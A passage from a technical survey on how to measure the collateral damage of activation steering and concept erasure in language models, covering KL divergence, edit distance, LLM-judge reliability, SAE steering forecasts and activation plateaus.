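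The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this control covered just six entries of the table. A single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate replies, explained about 64% of the variation in the table. Many side effects therefore reflect the same change in style, although about half of the significant ones remained largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed that pattern.

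The ranges include equal strengths in both directions, so if steering either way lowers a score by half a point, the slope is zero and the table shows no side effect. The table would therefore often miss damage from pushing activations outside their normal range, the first of Braun's two hypotheses. It is better suited to the second hypothesis, overlap between features, where reversing the vector should reverse the side effect. Tests found significant curvature for 12% to 23% of the fitted prompts, against 5% expected by chance, but it was usually slight. The table also misses some general damage because the degeneration tests exclude the strengths that would cause it.

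Side effects between two behaviours are often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. No symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair, and the similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

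Ong and colleagues therefore built an asymmetric forecast from unsteered text alone. They fitted a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers higher from those at the edited layer, and trained a probe r for each measured behaviour. The forecast for a steering vector v is the inner product ⟨Wv, r⟩, which estimates how much v changes the probe's score at the higher layer.

The forecast predicted the correct direction for 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects were modest, at 0.27 to 0.39. The forecast was worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple list of behaviours that tend to change no matter which behaviour is steered. But making that list requires steering many other behaviours first, while the forecast requires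 no steering. The forecast could therefore help researchers decide which behaviours to test, but it could not replace the tests.

### How far to trust a judge

Model judges can score thousands of replies on qualities that have no answer key. An error in their scores cancels in a comparison of steered and unsteered replies if it adds the same amount to every score, but not if it depends on style. For example, if a judge gives replies higher helpfulness scores just for being longer, any edit that lengthens replies will appear to make them more helpful.

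Ong and colleagues found that reply length accounted for at most 19% of the measured side effects. They also had a judge from another model family rescore a sample of replies, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the main judge's. This agreement suggests that the scores contain little random error, but both judges could make the same systematic errors.

Their check against human judgement was much weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and passed the chosen threshold of 0.70 on only four behaviours. With 20 replies, a measured correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, so some of the failures could be due to chance. The judge seems reliable for empathy (0.99) and for recognising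 harmful intent (1.00), but these data don't show whether it is reliable for most of the other behaviours.

### Does a lower KL preserve performance?

A KL of zero at every position would leave every answer unchanged, but this guarantee weakens quickly as KL rises. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and by Pinsker's inequality it is at most √(KL/2). If the model answers each question with one sampled token, its chance of being right cannot change by more than this distance. An average KL of 0.02 nats on the questions therefore limits the change in expected accuracy to 10 points, and a KL of 0.1 limits it to 22. For a 200-token solution at 0.02 nats per token, the total KL is 4 nats and the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The limit also doesn't apply to a model that always picks its most likely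 answer, because a small change in probabilities can change which of two nearly tied answers it picks.

Felicio measured how often the most likely token changes in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. This share grew roughly with the square root of KL, because a small disturbance moves the gap between the top two scores in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of that size. Halving the KL should therefore leave about 71% as many changed tokens.

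The share of top tokens that change at a given KL also depends on the model and the text. At an average KL of 0.02 nats, between about 2% and 8% of top tokens changed, mostly where two tokens had been nearly tied. Within one model and one set of texts, ranking compression methods by KL almost always gave the same order as ranking them by how many top tokens they changed. When the models and texts differed, 10.8% of pairs were misordered by KL, compared with 1.3% by total variation. Steering may not follow the same rule, because Felicio's explanation relies on the disturbance resembling random noise in the scores, while a steering vector pushes them in a consistent direction.

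A more direct test is to lower the KL on purpose and see what happens to performance. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, did this with a method called KL-then-steer. It fine-tunes the model so that steering barely alters its output on ordinary requests, by minimising

loss = E[KL(steered model being trained ‖ original unsteered model)],

where the average runs over ordinary prompts and randomly chosen steering vectors and strengths. This is the reverse KL. Unlike a representation edit, the training changes the model's weights. In principle the training could also cancel the intended effect of steering, but the harmful requests that steering was meant to handle were unlike the training prompts, and steering still worked on them.

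The table gives MT-Bench scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat, steered to be more cautious. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 rates the replies out of 10.

| Steering strength | Original model | After KL training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At strength 0.75, the two models were equally resistant on both tests of eliciting harmful replies, so this row is a matched comparison. The training recovered 0.50 of the 1.86 points lost to steering. At strength 0.5, it recovered 0.38 of the 0.48 points lost, but the models were only roughly equal in resistance. Lowering the KL on ordinary requests therefore seems to protect reply quality, but much less completely when steering is strong.

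These differences are not large for a test with 80 questions. If the gap between the two models' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gap has a standard error of 0.22. The gain of 0.38 would then be less than two standard errors, and the gain of 0.50 slightly more than two.

Siu and colleagues used KL as a filter instead of a training loss. They discarded any combination of layer and strength whose average KL on ordinary instructions, measured at the last token of the prompt, exceeded 0.1. Removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement, but it also made edits against refusal and hallucination more effective, so some of the increase in entanglement probably came from stronger steering. The large shifts in social behaviour described above occurred with the filter in place, so low KL at the start of a reply to an ordinary instruction does not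 prevent them.

Another way to protect ordinary inputs is to avoid steering them. Siu and colleagues applied the edit only when a prompt's activations resembled those of prompts that needed it. For refusal, this was as effective as steering without the KL filter, and entanglement was close to the level with the filter. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the method often applied the edit when it shouldn't have.

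Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make the decision gradual and take it separately for each token. For any edit f, their method uses

f′(h) = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)f(h),

where g(h) is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the activation resembles those from undesired text. They report a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping the model useful than the same edits achieve alone. In a version that trains the classifier and the edit together, an extra penalty keeps activations on neutral text close to their original values. The penalty therefore limits edit distance on ordinary inputs, where KL-then-steer limits the change in the model's predictions.

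## Where distance and behaviour rank edits differently

Edit distance and the behavioural measures often agree. On the same activations, LEACE makes a smaller edit than SAL, and in the concept-scrubbing experiment LEACE also raised the loss less in all seven models. But in the two-coordinate example, the eraser with the longest moves had the smallest effect on the output. Similar reversals happen in real models, although an unfair comparison can create a false reversal or hide a real one.

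### Conditions for a fair ranking

A matched comparison holds the on-target effect equal, but matching at one level may not settle the ranking. Suppose e is the on-target effect, and two edits have these KL divergences in nats:

first edit: 0.10e²

second edit: 0.04e² + 0.02e⁴

At e = 1 the second edit does less damage than the first (0.06 against 0.10), but at e = 2 it does more (0.48 against 0.40). The curves cross at about e = 1.73. Testing only one level could give either ranking, so it is safer to plot damage against on-target effect over the whole range of strengths that people might use.

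A control edit shows how much damage any edit of that size would do. For erasure, the control should remove the same number of directions as the real edit, as in the amnesic probing experiment.

The control should also follow the covariance of real activations. A uniformly random direction in d dimensions carries 1/d of the total variance on average. If a single direction in a 768-dimensional space carries half of the variance, projecting it out causes a mean squared change in the activations 384 times as large as projecting out a typical random direction. A random control would have the right rank but change the activations far too little.

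*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses a stricter control for steering vectors. Like many steering vectors, the control is the average difference between the activations of paired texts, but the texts are paired at random. It therefore has the covariance of real activations, and differs from a steering vector only because its pairs have no concept in common.

Both edits should also run on the same inputs and be compared input by input, because some inputs are much more sensitive than others to any edit. Suppose each edit's KL has a standard deviation of 1 nat across texts, and the two KLs have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the average KLs then has a standard error of 0.14 nats if each edit runs on a different 100 texts, and 0.045 nats if both run on the same 100. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* found that responses differed a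 lot between its 30 test activations, but in much the same way for every direction. Comparing directions within each activation showed that two concept directions, for wealth and gender, had more effect than random directions on at least 63% of the activations at every strength.

### Dividing damage by effect

Matching requires a search over strengths for every edit. Running each edit once and dividing its damage by its effect takes less compute. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) does this for steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where the edit adds the direction of one SAE feature to the activation of the last token. Duan defines the effect as the average length of the change in the vector of token scores, and reports KL per unit of effect as one of the ratios.

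The KL of a small edit grows with the square of its strength, so doubling the strength doubles the ratio of KL to effect, and every edit looks cleaner at a lower strength. Suppose edit A has an effect of 1 and a KL of 0.02 nats, while edit B has an effect of 3 and a KL of 0.09 nats. The ratios are 0.02 and 0.03, which favour A. But if A's KL grows with the square of its effect, A would have a KL of 0.18 nats at B's effect, twice B's.

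Dividing KL by the square of the effect would give the right ranking in this example, but it fails when KL isn't proportional to that square. In the earlier example of raising a 1% token's score by 5, this ratio would be about seven times as large for the full step as for a very small step in the same direction.

The denominator also counts every change in the scores, including unwanted ones. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the prediction unchanged but increases the measured effect, which lowers the ratio. In Pythia-70M, Duan compared features forecast to be clean with features forecast to be messy. With one version of the forecast, the two groups had practically the same KL (p = 0.92) but a significantly different KL per unit of effect (p = 0.002), because the clean features had a 17% larger effect. That would be an advantage if the extra effect were intended, but the measure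 doesn't distinguish intended effects from unintended ones.

Instead of KL, Duan's main measure of collateral damage uses the number of SAE features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the effect. Because of the threshold, this count isn't proportional to the edit's strength, even if every feature's change is. Suppose one edit changes 40 later features by 0.06 each, and another changes 10 by 0.08 and 50 by 0.03. The counts are 40 and 10. At twice the strength, they are 40 and 60, so the ranking reverses. If the two edits have equal effects at each strength, the ranking still reverses after dividing by the effect.

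Duan tested strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 in GPT-2 Small. When the strength rose from 0.5 to 1, the ratio for the clean features more than doubled, so the number of changed features must have risen roughly fourfold or more. The clean features did significantly less damage per unit of effect than the messy ones at both of these strengths. At strength 2 the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.20), although the two groups still had similar effects. The exact ratios are uncertain because they don't match Duan's main results for the same features, but the test suggests the conclusion depends on the strength.

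### Forecasting damage before steering

Duan tried to predict which features would steer cleanly without steering them first. The forecasts covered 300 features in each of four models and used statistics such as how close a feature's direction lies to neighbouring directions, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction would change the token scores if the later layers did nothing. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and measured numbers of changed later features, for features left out of the fitting. It also gives the damage per unit of effect when Duan used forecasts to select new features and steered with them on new texts.

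| Model | Rank correlation | Damage per effect, forecast clean | Damage per effect, forecast messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.56 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The difference in Pythia was not significant. The difference in Llama is the most convincing, because the two groups had almost identical effects. With an SAE four times as wide, the forecasts for Llama still worked, but the reduction in damage was no longer significant. The best predictor of damage was closeness to neighbouring directions in GPT-2, and the direct change in token scores in Pythia and Llama.

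The edits were very small. If the feature directions in GPT-2 have length one, as is usual, each edit moved the activation by one unit. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that two real activations, two layers lower in the same model, are about 82 units apart on average. The KL from Duan's edits in GPT-2 rounds to 0.000 nats. The forecasts might therefore not hold for steering strong enough to change what a model writes.

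### How well does length predict damage?

Duan's results also cover many edits in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. The feature directions all have the same length, so edit distance can't rank these edits. The number of later features each edit changed still varied, and the forecasts predicted part of that variation.

In Llama, the feature directions differ in length. Each edit adds a feature's direction once, so the edit distance is the length of that direction. Longer edits tended to change token scores more (rank correlation 0.73), but length was a poor guide to how many later features changed (0.41). With the wider SAE, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.35. Duan doesn't report a correlation between length and KL, and these figures come from edits at a single strength that weren't matched on their intended effect.

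In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added vectors of random direction and varying length to activations, rather than edits aimed at a concept, and measured the change in loss. Length had only a weak rank correlation with this change, and the effect of a perturbation varied by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. The gradient of the loss generally predicted the change better than length did, especially for small perturbations in later layers.

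These results may not carry over to KL. A small perturbation changes the loss in proportion to its component along the gradient, and that component can be close to zero for a random vector of any length. KL has no first-order term. For a random direction v, it depends on vᵀGv, where G is the output sensitivity matrix. If the output is about equally sensitive to r directions, vᵀGv varies around its average by a fraction of roughly √(2/r). With Shafran and Geva's estimates of 23 to 47 effective directions, this variation would be 20% to 30%. On a single input, length should therefore predict the KL of random perturbations fairly well. It should predict KL less well for real edits, because their directions are not random, and across inputs, because G changes.

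Olmo and colleagues also trained SAEs that use the gradient to select which features represent an activation. With the same number of active features, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard ones, but putting their reconstructions into the model raised the loss slightly less. In steering at equal length, their features raised the probability of the tokens they pointed towards more than five times as much on average as standard features did, and raised the probability of other tokens less. Edit distance would be the same for both kinds of feature, so it would not show this difference.

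### Reconstruction errors compared with random errors

An SAE doesn't reproduce an activation exactly, so replacing the activation with its reconstruction is a kind of unintended edit. An experiment on GPT-2 Small in early 2024 compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the random points, depending on the layer, and increased loss about two to four times as much. The gap remained when only one token's activation was replaced, so errors accumulating across tokens could not explain it.

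This seemed to suggest that SAEs discard information the model particularly needs. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but found that a random point was too weak a control. They instead used steps along the difference between two activations, drawn either from real text or from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. These steps caused a KL much closer to that of the reconstructions. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, but the gap varied considerably between layers.

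The matrix G helps explain why covariance matters. For steps in uniformly random directions, twice the average KL divided by the average squared length is tr(G)/d, the average sensitivity over all d directions. For steps with covariance proportional to Σ, the ratio becomes

tr(GΣ) / tr(Σ),

which weights the sensitivity of each direction by the variance along it. With G = diag(4, 0.04), uniformly random steps give a ratio of 2.02. If the activations have variances of 9 and 1 along the two axes, covariance-matched steps give (36 + 0.04)/10 = 3.60. If the variances are 1 and 9, they give only 0.44.

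GPT-2 resembles the first case, since Lee and Heimersheim's covariance-matched steps changed the output more than uniformly random ones. The output therefore tends to be more sensitive along directions where activations vary a lot. This is some evidence for weighting distance by the second moment, as COAST does, and against Mahalanobis distance, which gives those directions less weight. The evidence comes from one small model and isn't a direct test of either method.

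Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier control, which moved each activation towards another one. Each step followed the target minus the starting activation, so it also removed part of the starting activation. Steps with this subtraction changed the output more than steps without it. Without the subtraction, directions from real activations had almost the same effect as directions from the matched normal distribution. Covariance therefore seems to explain most of the average difference between real and uniformly random directions.

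Reconstructions can also have a large distance and a small KL. End-to-end SAEs are trained on the KL between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, instead of on distance alone. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a high reconstruction error but a low KL. Such training can leave large errors in directions that have little effect on the output. Distance would therefore rank an ordinary SAE above an end-to-end one, and KL would reverse that order.

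When Lee and Heimersheim extended the error directions of end-to-end SAEs, the KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For ordinary SAEs, the curve stayed close to that of the covariance-matched control. Like the end-to-end SAE errors, an edit chosen for its low KL at one strength could become very damaging at a slightly higher strength.

### Activation plateaus

In these experiments, as a change to an activation grows, its effect on later layers often stays small at first and then rises steeply. This initial range of small effects is called an activation plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found clear plateaus around activations that the model had computed from real text, and much less distinct ones around random points with the same mean and covariance. The effect of a change therefore depends on where it starts as well as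 on its size. Edits at several layers might do more harm than their separate effects suggest, because the first edit could move an activation to a place where the model is less robust to the second.

Plateaus can cause a mismatch between distance and KL in two ways. Inside a plateau, edits of very different lengths all have a KL close to zero. Near the edge, direction can matter more than length. Suppose the plateau ends at a distance of 12 along one direction and 5 along another. An edit of length 10 along the first may barely change the output, while an edit of length 6 along the second could change it drastically. Plateaus are also easy to miss in KL plots, which is why *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* mainly measured the distance between final-layer activations instead.

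*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards different directions while keeping their length fixed. The resulting KL divergence was up to about 70 times as large for the most sensitive directions as for the least sensitive ones.

The paper then tested whether a quadratic norm could describe where the plateau ends. It moved activations along mixtures of two directions and fitted the curve

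x^p + y^p = 1

to the points where the response crossed a threshold. Here x and y are the amounts of movement along the two directions, each divided by the amount needed to cross the threshold along that direction alone. A quadratic norm would give p = 2, which is a circle in these units. A larger p means that an even mixture has to go further than either direction alone.

The median p was 2.30 for concept directions from paired texts and 2.02 for directions from randomly paired texts. The mean p for concept directions was also above 2 in five other models. These results support the idea that models are especially sensitive to the directions they use for features, though the paper says other explanations are possible.

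The departure from a quadratic norm matters little for ranking edits. An even mixture of two directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a quadratic norm predicts, or about 1.05 times for p = 2.30. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 100 features, the factor would be about 1.35. Both factors are small compared with a 70-fold range in sensitivity. A quadratic norm could therefore rank directions reasonably well, provided its weights reflect where the plateau ends and not just how flat it is at the starting point.

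### When two models agree but differ inside

The converse question is whether a low KL guarantees that activations have changed little. Theorems address this for two separately trained models that both compute their predictions from final vectors and unembedding vectors in the usual way. If the models make identical predictions, and the vectors of one span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final vectors into the other's, so a linear probe can read the same attributes from both.

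Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have dissimilar representations when their predictions are only nearly identical. In their first model, all unembedding vectors have the same length ρ, and each input's final vector is closest to the unembedding vector of one token. The second model assigns the same unembedding vectors to different tokens and moves the final vectors to match. Each input keeps its most likely token, but its final vector has different neighbours.

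As ρ grows, both models become nearly certain of the same token for each input, so the KL divergence between their outputs approaches zero. The final vectors do not change, and no linear map takes one model's vectors to the other's. In a numerical example, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while a similarity measure that equals 1 for linearly related vectors stayed at about 0.001.

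KL gives so little weight to unlikely tokens that it can stay small even when their log-probabilities change a lot. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, and another model swaps them, the KL is only 0.0009 nats, although the log-probability of each token has changed by 9.2.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in trained image classifiers. The cluster of truck images lay between the car and ship clusters in one classifier, and between the car and horse clusters in another. But the KL between these classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training produces very different representations when the KL is tiny.

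The guarantee returns if one replaces KL with a different measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance d as the root mean square length of the difference between two models' token scores, after shifting each model's scores to average zero on each input. They prove that final vectors are close to linearly related when d is small enough. KL limits d only if neither model gives any token a probability below some τ, which should be less than 1/3:

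2 × KL ≤ d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ = 10⁻⁶ and a KL of 0.001 nats, these limits allow any d from about 0.04 to 870. The upper limit corresponds to a typical change of almost 3 in each token's score. Real language models give many tokens even lower probabilities, which raises the upper limit further.

The 2026 paper also shows a loss of readable concepts in practice. A teacher model learned to classify birds, and a linear classifier could identify attributes such as crest colour from its final vectors with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise KL from the teacher matched its accuracy on bird species, but a linear classifier could identify the attributes from their vectors with only 6% accuracy, compared with 72% to 75% for students trained on versions of logit distance. The students trained on KL also ended up with a higher KL from the teacher, so this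 is not a comparison at equal KL.

An edit to a single model leaves the unembedding matrix in place, so it can't assign the vectors to different tokens as the 2025 construction does. Suppose an edit changes the final vector by Δ, and let W be the unembedding matrix after subtracting the average row from each row. The centred scores then change by WΔ. If the smallest singular value σ of W is positive, we have

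‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖WΔ‖/σ.

Small changes in the scores therefore limit the edit distance without involving an unknown linear map. If the KL is exactly zero, Δ must be zero too.

The problem with unlikely tokens applies to edits. When a prediction is nearly certain, a large edit to the final vector can produce a tiny KL divergence and still change what a linear probe can read from that vector. The limits involving τ also hold, because they depend only on the two sets of predictions, but they are just as loose.

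If the layers after an edit don't use some direction, the edit can move activations any distance along it, or erase an attribute stored there, and the KL will still be exactly zero. Nielsen and colleagues describe the theory needed for layers before the final vector as an open problem. Most erasure and steering acts on those layers, so a low KL can't replace a probe for the attribute that should survive.

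### Causes of disagreement

Several causes can affect the same comparison, and a ranking may change when any one of them does.

| Cause | How it changes the ranking | Measure it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The output is much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so the shorter of two edits can do more damage. *FishBack* uses this to choose its steps. | Edit distance |
| Input | An edit with a small average distance may make its largest moves on the most sensitive inputs. | Average edit distance |
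| Step size | The KL can stay near zero on a plateau and then rise steeply, so two edits may change places as their strength increases. | KL per unit of effect, and the quadratic formula for KL |
| Layers edited | Later layers may repair the damage from an edit at one layer, but have less chance to do so when every layer is edited. | KL or loss from single-layer tests, when the real edit covers many layers |
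| Invertibility | An invertible affine edit leaves every attribute as linearly readable as before, even if it ruins the output. | Refitted probes |
| Choice of text | An edit may barely change predictions on web pages but change replies a lot, or make one kind of text easier to predict and another harder. | KL and perplexity on a fixed text |
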